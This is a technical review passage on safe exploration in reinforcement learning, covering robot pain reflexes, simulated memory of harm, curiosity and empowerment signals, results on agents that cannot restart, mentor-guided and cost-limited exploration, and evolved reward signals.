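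The robot sorts these signals into four classes. With no pain, it compensates for the contact and continues its task. With light pain, it retracts smoothly and then returns. With moderate pain, it retracts faster and farther. With severe pain, it abandons the task and goes limp, holding up only its own weight, until a person helps it. This reduces the risk of worsening the damage by moving.

Kuehn and Haddadin tested the reflexes on a real KUKA arm with a fingertip sensor in place of the virtual skin. The arm retreated when a person pressed the sensor. When the arm touched a cup of boiling water, it moved each joint by five degrees and waited four seconds before returning. The researchers chose the thresholds and most of the movements by hand, and the robot learned nothing from the contact.

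*Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* reports that pain in robotics often triggers reflexes that adapt little or not at all, and proposes using pain as feedback for learning. Feng and Zeng (2022), in *A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network*, wanted robots to learn to protect themselves, and modelled both the injuries a robot expects and those it has already sustained.

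Researchers still study reflexes in their own right. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a robot arm covered with ten pressure pads. A program converts the rise in pressure on a pad into a pain score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 for rises below 6 hectopascals, 0.35 at 12, and 1 at 20 or above.

Fifteen people tried three reflexes. The first, a uniform reflex, made the same movement wherever a person touched the arm. The second imitated human withdrawal and depended on both the place and the pressure of the touch. The third moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. The uniform reflex got the most votes for feeling safest, seven more than the runner-up, and participants said it was easy to predict. The human-like reflex didn't come first on any measure.

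But a reflex can feel safe without being safe. In some postures, both the uniform and the human-like reflex could push the touched pad towards the person, while the third reflex always moved it away. The study measured people's impressions, so it can't show which reflex would prevent the most damage.

After each reflex, the arm returns to its earlier position and resumes its task. If the task itself causes the harmful contact, the contact will happen again. A reflex can limit the damage from each contact, but to prevent further contacts the robot has to remember what it was doing when the harm occurred.

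### One body and an unknown rate of wear

*Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026) studies how much a memory of harm helps an agent that has only one body. Some bodies wear out faster than others under the same work, and the agent never learns which kind it has. Its program is fixed before its life begins, so it can't retrain itself. It can only record its readings of a number that rises with harm.

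Each period of work reduces the body's integrity M:

M(next) = M − d/κ

Here d is the wear from the work and κ is the body's hidden resistance to wear. Suppose κ is either 1 or 2 and M starts at 1. Once d totals 0.02, M is 0.98 or 0.99, a difference too small for a noisy sensor to detect. Once d totals 0.4, M is 0.6 or 0.8. The difference is now easy to detect, but the weaker body has already lost 40% of its integrity, so the agent can learn its resistance only by wearing down the body that this knowledge was supposed to protect.

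A second limitation is that the signal registers harm from an activity only while the agent is doing it. The signal is the activity's load on the body multiplied by a factor that grows as the body wears, so it disappears when the agent switches to other work.

Each year, the agent divides its time among the available activities. It picks the shares aⱼ that maximise its expected output while keeping the total felt cost under a limit τ:

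maximise Σ aⱼyⱼ subject to Σ aⱼcⱼ ≤ τ

Here yⱼ is the estimated output of activity j and cⱼ is its remembered cost, which is 0 if the agent has never tried the activity or has forgotten it. The felt cost therefore limits which mixtures of work are allowed, somewhat like a safety critic's threshold, instead of penalizing the reward.

Forgetting is dangerous because the agent treats unknown work as harmless. Maass's main example is a floor layer whose knees wear out. Laying floors has an output of 100 and a knee load of 90. Carpet work has an output of 90 and a load of 75, and screed work, which prepares the surface under a floor, has an output of 75 and a load of 55. To simplify, suppose the worker does one kind of work all year, its felt cost equals its load, and the limit is 60.

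| Year | No memory | Remembers only last year | Remembers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laying | Laying | Laying |
| 2 | Laying | Carpet | Carpet |
| 3 | Laying | Laying | Screed |
| 4 | Laying | Carpet | Screed |

Without memory, the harm from every job counts as 0 when the worker chooses, so the limit never rules out a job. A worker who remembers only the last year leaves floor laying for carpet, the best-paid alternative. A year later, the worker remembers the harm from carpet but has forgotten the harm from floor laying, and goes back. Only a worker who remembers both moves on to screed and stays there.

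Maass proves the general version. When the limit takes effect, the agent moves to the highest-reward task whose harm it doesn't know, however harmful that task actually is. If the agent has no memory, the limit never takes effect, so the signal has no value.

### Two thousand simulated knees

Maass tested this on 2,000 simulated floor layers, each starting work at 16 and retiring no later than 65. The model has eight kinds of work, which a worker can combine within limits. Its rate of cartilage loss comes from published measurements. A worker has to leave the trade when output falls below half the healthy level. Maass simulated each body several times with different ways of responding to wear. All of Maass's results, including those for robots, come from simulation.

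| Response | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels, remembers only the last year | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels and remembers | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Cautious from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| Trained on many lives, feels nothing | 59.2 | 33.4 |
| Trained on many lives, feels and remembers | 59.9 | 32.9 |

Feeling and remembering together added 4.4 working years. Of the 2,000 bodies, 69.3% gained working years and none lost any. The rest reached 65 even at full effort, so they had no years to gain. However, the protection lowered career output for 23.1% of the bodies.

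The signal without lasting memory added only 0.5 to 1.0 years, depending on how the program chose between equally good plans for the worker. Workers without lasting memory went back to the heavy work an average of 6.6 times after leaving it, while workers with memory never did. In their last five working years, workers with memory spent 36% of their time on the gentlest tasks, compared with 1% for those without it.

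The gain also depends on how much bodies differ in their resistance to wear, which Maass had to assume. Across a wide range of assumptions, the gain varied from 3.1 to 5.6 years, and no body lost working years.

### When knowledge replaces pain

Workers who were cautious from the first day lasted until 61.5, almost two years longer than those who felt and remembered, but they produced less. Maass doesn't accept them as a fair baseline because, unlike a newcomer to the trade, they already know which work is gentlest.

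That restriction is reasonable for testing how much pain helps an agent that doesn't know what will harm it, but a designer can often supply the missing knowledge. In an appendix, Maass gives simulated workers a fixed estimate of how hard each task is on the knees, and no sense of pain. The version with the highest output produced 37.0, more than the 36.1 produced by workers who felt and remembered pain, and worked until about the same age.

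Results from agents trained with PPO over about 20,000 simulated careers support the same conclusion. Even without a pain signal, these agents worked until age 59.2, because training had already taught them to spare their knees. Adding the pain signal and the memory of harm extended their careers by only 0.65 years and reduced their output by 0.54.

A workplace rule can also replace the pain signal. When Maass capped every worker's kneeling time, those who felt and remembered pain stopped work a year earlier on average than those who felt none, and 43.6% of bodies lost working years. The cap already protected the knees, so the extra caution mostly reduced output. Maass objects that the cap reflects how real floor layers behave, and that they may kneel less because their knees hurt.

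### Three conditions for a useful signal

Maass gives three conditions that must all hold for the signal to be worth having:

1. The agent can't predict the threat to its own body in advance.
2. Avoiding the threat is cheap.
3. Ignoring it is expensive.

If the agent can predict the threat, a fixed schedule protects it just as well. The other two conditions come from comparing costs in a simple model where harm arrives as sudden accidents. After a first accident, switching to lighter work pays if

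c < (p⁺ − p)L

Here c is the output lost per step by switching to light work, L is the loss from an accident, and p⁺ and p are the chances per step of another accident during heavy and light work. If these chances are 5% and 1% and L is 10, the agent should switch if it loses less than 0.4 per step. Maass proves that the signal is useless if any of the three conditions fails, but not that it always helps when they all hold.

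A simulated planetary rover fails the first condition, because its wear is predictable from its load. A rover that sensed its wear lasted 195.8 months longer than one that drove at full effort. A rover that drove cautiously without sensing its wear lasted 181.2 months longer, so sensing added only 14.6 months.

A simulated care robot, which lifts patients, gained far more from the signal, serving for 323.3 months with it and 51.5 without. But adding a memory cut its service to 289.2 months. Unlike the floor layer, this robot senses wear in each motor and has data on how much each task loads each motor. It can therefore calculate the wear that other tasks would cause without a memory of them. The memory only pushed it further towards gentle tasks, so it protected itself too much and did less work.

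Maass then built a fourth simulation to fit all three conditions. Each machine in a fleet can do eight kinds of work with about equal rewards, but a hidden defect makes one kind dangerous for that machine. Accidents make further accidents more likely, and the third destroys the machine. Trained agents with both the signal and the memory lost 15% of their machines. Without the signal they lost 55%, and without the memory 53%. The protection was hard to learn, however, and agents with both lost 38% when training kept their choices more random.

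The memory doesn't have to be a separate part of the program. When Maass trained the fleet with a different search method, agents without the memory module lost no machines, while agents that didn't receive the harm signal lost 61% of theirs. The agents without the module received their own previous actions as inputs, so once they had stopped doing the dangerous work, they could detect this and keep avoiding it. They still avoided it when Maass removed those inputs, probably because the harm signal depends on what the agent has just done.

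## Curiosity, empowerment and uncertainty: how exploration signals affect danger

Fear models, safety critics and pain can keep an agent away from harm, but they don't help it find a distant goal. The corridor walker with a fear model stopped falling into the pit but reached the goal hardly any sooner. To speed up the search, researchers reward agents for visiting unfamiliar places or for learning something new. They designed most of these rewards without danger in mind, so an agent can earn one the first time it walks off a ledge.

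### Novelty, prediction error and information gain

The simplest exploration signal comes from counting visits. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, define the novelty of a state s as:

novelty = −log(N(s)/N)

N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited s, and N is the total number of visits to all states. After 1,000 total visits, a state that the agent has visited 500 times has a novelty of 0.7, and one it has visited once has a novelty of 6.9. The formula does not depend on what happens in the state. In the corridor, the pit is at first exactly as novel as the unvisited cells to the right, so novelty draws the walker towards both. The pit's attraction fades only through repeated falls, each of which adds to its visit count.

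Curiosity based on prediction error rewards the agent when its predictions turn out wrong. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, use this version:

curiosity = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The function φ turns an observation, such as a screen image, into a shorter list of numbers. The model f predicts that list for the next observation x′ from the current observation x and the action a. A hazard attracts this agent as long as the model can't predict what will happen there. A silent drop into a pit soon becomes predictable, but a crash that scatters debris differently each time could keep attracting the agent for much longer.

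Information gain rewards the agent for what its model learns from an observation, instead of for the surprise itself:

information gain = E[KL(model after ‖ model before)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and E averages over the outcomes the model predicts. If an action always has the same result, the agent soon has nothing left to learn from it. In Mantiuk and colleagues' version, a single fall raises the predicted probability of falling again with the same action to about 99%. The agent still has to fall once to learn this, and because the model keeps separate counts for each combination of position, direction and action, the agent may fall once for each way into the hazard.

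All three signals therefore draw an agent towards hazards it has not yet encountered. They differ mainly in how many accidents the agent has before this attraction weakens.

### Why curious agents in video games avoid dying

Despite this, curious agents often play video games quite carefully. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. With one choice of φ, the agents scored higher than randomly acting agents in 75% of the Atari games, even though they never received the game score.

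The researchers also hid the end-of-episode signal from the learning program, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step the player stays alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, death is just another change of screen, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

Dying in these games usually lowers the agent's curiosity reward, because it sends the player back to the beginning, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. In *Breakout*, the pattern of missing bricks becomes more complicated the longer the agent survives, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall.

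This protection is stronger the farther the agent has to travel after dying to get back to something new. Suppose the newest part of a game gives a curiosity reward of 1 per step, everything before it gives 0, and γ = 0.99. Staying alive there is worth 100. If the agent needs 200 steps to return after dying, death is worth 13, so the agent has a strong reason to survive. If it needs only ten steps, death is worth 90. In the corridor there is no protection, because from cell 1 a fall and a step to the right both put the walker back at cell 2.

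Curiosity can also lead an agent to seek death instead of avoiding it. This would happen if each death returned the player to a randomly generated level, or if there were many different ways to die, because dying would then produce new observations.

When death is final, the agent does not restart from a familiar state. If the terminal state has its usual value of 0, an agent that dies loses all its future curiosity reward. An agent can learn to avoid this loss by dying many times in a simulator, but a robot with only one life cannot learn this way.

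### The attraction of noise

Prediction error is also a poor reward when the result of an action is truly random, because even a perfect model can't predict it and the reward never fades. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent finds a television that shows random channels and never leaves it.

Burda and colleagues tested curious agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward only at the far end. An agent trained on that reward alone never found the goal, but agents that were also curious nearly always learned to reach it. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, the curious agents learned drastically more slowly, although some still learned to reach the goal with enough training.

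A television is harmless, but slippery ground, turbulence and heavy traffic are also hard to predict. Their unpredictability may lead a curious robot to spend its time where accidents happen.

Information gain should in theory solve this problem, since a random process has only a few fixed probabilities to learn. In *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024) trained agents in mazes with a related signal, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's estimate of the hidden state of its surroundings. Random noise should therefore earn little reward. Their agents resisted noise that hindered agents driven by prediction error. This makes exploration more efficient but not necessarily safer, because entering a pit for the first time also gives the agent new information.

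### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

Here I is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. If each action has only one possible result, the empowerment in bits is log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach in one step. In the middle of the corridor it is 1 bit, because the walker can reach two cells. At the bottom of a smooth-walled hole it is 0, because every action leaves the walker where it is. It is also 0 on ice so slippery that the agent slides in a random direction whatever it does.

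Empowerment therefore draws an agent away from traps and places where it would lose control. However, looking one step ahead may not be enough. Cell 1 also has an empowerment of 1 bit, because falling into the pit counts as one of two possible results. Over three steps, the walker can reach four cells from the middle of the corridor (2 bits) but only three from cell 1 (about 1.6 bits). Empowerment also misses any harm that leaves the agent in control, such as a broken vase.

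*Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Rifel, 2025) proposes penalising robots for moves that lead to low empowerment, because they are unlikely to recover from such states. It describes tests on a pendulum and on a robot arm that must avoid certain zones, but gives only expected results.

### Lava and ice

Mantiuk and colleagues compared these signals in a small grid world containing lava, ice and walls. Lava ends the episode. On ice, the agent may slip into a different cell from the one it was heading for. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right. It starts in the upper right corner and has to get out through a narrow gap between walls and lava. It can reach a larger area at the bottom right by a short route across the ice or a longer one on firm ground.

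The agents received no task reward. Each learned a table of how its actions changed its position and direction, and used it to plan how to collect as much of its own signal as possible. The researchers ran each version five times, for 10,000 steps each time.

The agent driven by information gain explored the most but died often, because it kept returning to the ice to learn the probabilities of slipping and sometimes slipped into the lava. The expected gain from each new observation of a random process shrinks gradually, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations, so the ice kept providing some reward long after the firm ground had become familiar.

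The agent driven by empowerment never died, but it never left its starting position either. Judging by the table, it probably stayed because the model predicts the same outcome for every action in a cell until the agent has tried one there. The calculated empowerment of every unvisited cell is therefore 0, however safe the cell is, so the agent has nothing to gain by going there.

The agent that added the two signals together did better than agents that used either alone. It explored most of the grid and had the best ratio of discoveries to deaths. Information gain gave it a reason to try new cells, and empowerment gave it a reason to return only to cells where it had learned that it could control its movements. The combined reward was highest in places that were controllable but not yet fully explored.

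Judging agents by the ratio means accepting deaths in exchange for discoveries, which makes sense in a simulator. For a robot that cannot restart after dying, the number of deaths matters more, and the agent with the combined signal avoided uncontrollable places only after it had recognised them as such.

Combining empowerment with information gain helped again, but the benefit was smaller and less clear when the agent had to learn its own description of the world. In this second experiment, Mantiuk and colleagues used DreamerV3, a program that learns a compressed model of its surroundings from images, and trained it for a million steps in the same grid. Driven by empowerment alone, it explored the whole starting room but could not get through the gap.

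To separate danger from randomness, they trained DreamerV3 in four kinds of grid, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They then tested it on new layouts with only a task reward. Novelty and information gain had prepared it best for predictable grids, and empowerment for random ones. The combined signals generally did at least as well as the best single signal.

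Each signal also failed in its own way. With the novelty signal, the agent barely explored because the program's internal description of familiar places kept changing slightly, which made them count as new. With the empowerment signal, the agent stayed in open areas far from walls and lava in predictable grids. With the information gain signal, it fixated on walls that moved at random.

The last failure seems to conflict with Tinker and colleagues' result, because both programs measured how much an observation changed an estimate of the hidden state. The results probably differ because flicker affects only what the agent sees, whereas a moving wall changes the state itself. Each new observation of the wall then gives the agent information it could not have predicted, however good its model is.

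### An agent that has to try everything

Agents in a grid world restart after falling into lava. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that cannot restart. They asked what happens if such an agent is guaranteed to eventually become optimal in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

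An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches, over time, the best that any policy could achieve from its current position. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because an agent in a trap where every action gives a reward of 0 already meets it. Cohen and colleagues prove that even this weak requirement is dangerous.

Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. They call this second assumption No Heaven. Under these assumptions, for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than a negligible probability.

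If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They acknowledge that the word would not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But an agent in the real world would lose most of its other abilities if it lost every means of self-destruction, since even a pen gives a person the means to do serious harm.

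The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to jump off a cliff but jumps only twice. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the third jump, after which every reward is 1. Nothing the agent has experienced distinguishes the two. Jumping is the best action in the second environment, so an agent that never jumps again is not optimal there. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent must jump a third time. The same argument applies to every later jump, and to any other plan of any length that a computer could carry out.

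If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, however small, the agent's chance of survival approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

The theorem shows that designers of agents for dangerous environments should not aim for a guarantee that the agent will become optimal in every environment. It doesn't mean that a particular robot will destroy itself, because it sets no time limit and ordinary algorithms such as PPO have no such guarantee. Cohen and colleagues add that algorithms that make the usual assumption that the agent can always return to earlier states may fail catastrophically where it can't.

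An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by leaving some possibilities unexplored. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability and maximises its expected reward, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the date will never come.

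At the first step, trying the risky action has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its belief that the date will never come rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should stop. It may miss out on a better reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

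Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. It usually acts on its current beliefs but sometimes lets the mentor choose its actions. It is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information from watching the mentor for a while.

Mentee has two proven properties: it eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. The second holds because Mentee starts with a limited amount of uncertainty, so it has only a limited amount to learn.

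In an experiment, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than the mentor, because it could return to cells it had learned were rewarding. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

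This makes only the exploration safe. The mentee may still walk into a trap while acting on its own beliefs if it wrongly expects a reward there. The mentor also has to be trustworthy.

An alternative is to let the agent explore while an overseer blocks its dangerous actions, as a program did in the *Pong* experiments. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the overseer can recognise danger in time. But they argue that in a complex environment, there may be a very dangerous sequence of actions that a mentor never carries out, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, but also fails to recognise as dangerous when an agent attempts it. For example, an experienced technician may follow a safe procedure every day without knowing which departures from it would cause an explosion.

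### Optimism and pessimism about the unknown

Without a mentor, an agent has to decide how to treat places it has little data on. Many methods train several models on the same data and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, σ. The agent can then add a multiple of σ to an action's expected reward or subtract one from it.

Suppose a familiar action has an expected reward of 0.6 with no uncertainty, and an unfamiliar one has an expected reward of 0.5 with an uncertainty (σ) of 0.3. An optimistic agent adds σ to the expected reward, so it values the unfamiliar action at 0.8 and tries it. A pessimistic agent subtracts σ instead, which gives 0.2, and chooses the familiar action. SAGE, the driving system that counts uncertainty as part of fear, is pessimistic in this sense.

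Pessimism can protect an agent from a hazard before its first accident there, which novelty and information gain can't do, but it also treats every unfamiliar place as a hazard. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how pessimism keeps agents trained on recorded data close to what the recordings cover, so they collect little of the new data that would let them improve.

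### SOOPER: exploring within a cost limit

SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combines optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of cost, a separate measure of harm. It subtracts nothing from the task reward.

The designer sets a limit d on the total cost of an episode and supplies a cautious policy that is known to stay under it. This policy may come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it doesn't have to be good at the task. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

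cost so far + γᵗQ(s, a) < d

Here t is the number of steps taken so far. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes action a and then follows the cautious policy. It adds up the predicted cost and a multiple of σ for every future step. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy.

Suppose the cost limit is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 4, and the models predict a further 3. In familiar surroundings, uncertainty might add 1, for a total of 8, so the agent goes ahead. In unfamiliar surroundings, it might add 4, for a total of 11, so the cautious policy takes over. SOOPER hands over control to stop exploration, unlike Mentee, which does so to explore.

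Between episodes, SOOPER improves its own policy by practising inside its learned model. For each step it receives:

task reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand)σ

The exploration bonus encourages the agent to look for better policies among those that already pass the safety check, while the expansion bonus encourages it to collect data that will allow more policies to pass. Both bonuses are multiples of the same σ, so the agent seeks out uncertainty as far as the safety check allows. As the models improve, σ shrinks and the agent can explore further.

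A practice run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the check whenever it can get more reward by staying in control. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs remained high in the two tasks they examined.

They prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays under the limit in every episode. They also bound the total reward that SOOPER loses over N episodes compared with the best safe policy, by a quantity proportional to:

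Γ^(7/2)√N

Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, as it does when the environment is smooth enough.

The proofs assume that the cautious policy is safe, that the environment changes smoothly, and that σ correctly reflects the models' errors. The last assumption is hard to check for neural networks, because their predictions can agree and still be wrong. The limit applies to expected total cost, so it doesn't rule out a rare but serious accident. Wendl and colleagues list as open problems setting limits on particular dangerous states and learning in a single life without restarts.

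In five simulated tasks, the cautious policy came from a simulator with slightly different physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five, and earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within it. SOOPER was then trained on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the limit throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's energy, so a gentle touch counted for much less than a crash at full speed.

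The results depended on the size of the bonus and the quality of the cautious policy. In a task where a cart had to swing a pole upright, a small bonus left the agent with too narrow a range of safe policies, and a large one made it spend too much time exploring. In a navigation task, a cautious policy that just braked whenever the check failed also limited unsafe behavior, but the agent learned more slowly than with one that already had some ability to reach goals.

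### Moving along the edge of the known

SOOPER keeps changing its policy while it operates, so nobody can test the final version in advance. Roknilamouki and colleagues instead train an exploring policy entirely in a simulator and then freeze it. The policy should perform its task and collect data near the edge of the region where the simulator is reliable, without going far beyond it. Engineers can use the data to improve the simulator before training the next policy.

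The method needs a function U(s) that gives the uncertainty at each state, and a target level U_mid that the designer considers an acceptable risk. Rewarding the agent for being in states where U is close to U_mid fails because the agent can find one such state and stay there, collecting the reward at every step. Roknilamouki and colleagues call this failure parking.

They avoid it by rewarding movement instead of position:

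r′ = α⟨∇U, Δ⟩ + β⟨W∇U, Δ⟩

Δ is the agent's step, and ∇U is an arrow pointing in the direction of the fastest rise in uncertainty. The angle brackets multiply two arrows, giving a positive number when they point in roughly the same direction and a negative number when they point in opposite directions. W turns an arrow by a right angle.

The two weights depend on where the agent is:

α = tanh(U_mid − U)

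β = 1 − |tanh(U_mid − U)|

When uncertainty is below the target, α is positive and the agent earns a reward for moving towards the unknown. When uncertainty is above the target, α is negative and the agent earns a reward for turning back. Exactly at the target, α is 0 and β is 1, so the agent earns a reward only for moving along the edge. An agent that stands still earns nothing because its step has zero length.

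The first term alone would not keep the agent moving. It works like height on a hill, where a walker gains nothing on a level path and has no net gain after returning to the start. The second term rewards the agent for every lap.

Roknilamouki and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had up to 60 steps to reach a goal in a flat, square world containing a region of high uncertainty. By the end of training, the robot spent more than 75% of its time near the edge of that region, up from about 10%. The rate of unsafe moves into the region's interior fell to zero in all five runs. The robot also reached the goal in nearly every episode, usually after circling the region for most of the available time. A robot rewarded for its position went almost straight to the goal and gathered data from only a small part of the edge.

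This is a very simple test. The researchers wrote the uncertainty function by hand, so the robot never had to handle a wrong estimate. The test also has only two dimensions, so the robot can go round an edge in only two ways. With more dimensions, the edge is a surface, and the robot might circle one narrow loop forever without exploring the rest.

The method also equates danger with uncertainty, but a state can have one without the other. If the simulator models a pit perfectly, U is low at the pit's rim and the exploration reward does not discourage the robot from approaching. The designer has to add a separate penalty for falling in.

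## Signals obtained without the agent's own accidents: evolution and human data

A designer can add a penalty for falling into a pit only after learning that the pit exists. An agent can also get a sense of danger from others before its first accident. Animals are born with some fears because ancestors without them left fewer descendants, and people can pass on what they know through examples, labels or their bodies' reactions. Sanchez and colleagues used human knowledge to train a fear model on 38 prepared examples. The agent gets such knowledge without having the accidents itself, but the knowledge may fit the surroundings it came from better than the agent's own.

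### An inherited sense of good and bad

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let a simulated population evolve its own reward. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls, and carnivores that hunt them. No designer scores their moves. Agents that find food and avoid injury live long enough to reproduce, and the others die.

Each agent has two small neural networks. The action network chooses a move from what the agent senses, and the evaluation network E turns the same information into a single number that rates the situation. After each move, the agent computes a reward from the change in this rating:

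r = E(now) − E(before)

The agent becomes more likely to make the same move in a similar situation if the rating went up, and less likely if it went down. An agent whose evaluation network gives lower ratings when a carnivore is near therefore receives a penalty for approaching one, even if no carnivore has ever bitten it.

Only the action network changes during an agent's life. Offspring inherit their parents' starting weights for both networks, with small random changes, but not anything their parents learned. Evolution must therefore find a good evaluation network purely by removing agents with bad ones.

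In Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, Ackley describes looking for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" possible and settling on death. Learning from death is very slow because a death doesn't show which of an agent's thousands of moves was the mistake, or whether the action network or the evaluation network caused it.

Evolution also selects for something slightly different from individual safety. According to *Out of Control*, Ackley edited the genes of some successful agents by hand so that they could use resources they had overlooked. The edited agents scored higher than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations.

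### Testing the idea again

The original study reported few of its settings and no statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) therefore rebuilt its world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent. An agent loses a tenth of its full health when a carnivore attacks it or when it collides with a wall. A trial ends when every agent is dead or after 2,000 steps.

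| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit and learn | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learn but don't inherit | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3% |
| Move at random | 864 | 3% |
| Inherit but don't learn | 837 | 2% |

Populations that both inherited and learned lasted longest, as in the original study, but only 60 steps longer than those that only learned. More surprisingly, learning helped even when selection had not shaped the evaluation networks, possibly because a population lasts until its last member dies, and a few random evaluation networks will happen to be good.

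Inheritance without learning did worse than moving at random, so 2,000 steps may be too short for selection to have much effect. How an agent represented its policy mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations that learned without inheriting lasted 1,149 steps, longer than populations with neural networks that did both.

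### Good instincts and a bad evaluation network

Ackley and Littman ran their simulated world for more than three million steps. Over that time, a good action network could hide a bad evaluation network, an effect they called shielding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo explain that a well-adapted, hard-wired action network insulates a badly adapted learning system from selection.

Suppose an agent is born with a strong tendency to turn away from carnivores, and a mutation makes its evaluation network rate them as good. The agent rarely gets close to a carnivore, so it rarely receives the reward. It lives about as long as its relatives, so natural selection doesn't remove the mutation, and it spreads. If a faster carnivore then arrives and turning away no longer works, the agent needs to learn a new response, but its evaluation network will reward it for each step toward the carnivore.

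An agent's safe behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its internal signal is sound. A designer could test the signal by resetting the action network and checking whether the agent learns to avoid danger again.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, built three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. Entering a state changes the agent's fitness by −1, 0 or +1, but the agent never receives these numbers. An inherited reinforcement network rates each new state. In one design, the agent strengthens the action it has just taken if the rating is above 0.5 and weakens it otherwise.

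In another design, a second network learns to predict the rating that each action will lead to, and the agent favours actions with high predictions. When agents inherited this prediction network, their reinforcement networks stayed fairly inaccurate. Batali and Grundy then gave every newborn agent a random prediction network, so that it had no instincts. These agents performed much worse, but evolution produced more accurate reinforcement networks because the agents had nothing else to rely on.

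### When learning from an inherited signal pays

Learning from an inherited signal did not always help. The table compares agents that act only on instinct with agents of the first design. It shows average fitness per action after 200 generations, over ten runs. In each round, the agent meets all 16 states once.

| World | Instinct only | Learning for 100 rounds | Learning for 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
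| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Learning reliably raised fitness only in small-world. Batali and Grundy explain this by splitting the problem into finding which states are good and finding which actions lead to them. In small-world, both parts are fairly easy, but going straight from a state to its best action is harder. Evolution can find which states are good, and each agent can then learn how to reach them. In the other two worlds, splitting the problem didn't make it easier. Early mistakes also lower a learner's fitness, because fitness is averaged over its whole life.

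Even the successful reinforcement networks were inaccurate, but their errors were sometimes useful. From state 12 of small-world, an agent can reach state 13, which is harmful, or states 14 and 15, which are neutral. One evolved network rated state 14 at 0.745, almost as if it were a good state. Because the agent can only strengthen or weaken an action, a network that gave high ratings only to good states would have discouraged all four actions in state 12 equally. Because this network overrated state 14, the agent learned to go there and avoid the harmful state.

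This distortion helps only because of where actions lead in small-world. If a move from state 12 led to a good state instead of state 15, the agent would have little reason to prefer it to state 14. Batali and Grundy evolved and tested each population in the same world, so they did not measure how much such a change would hurt the agents' performance.

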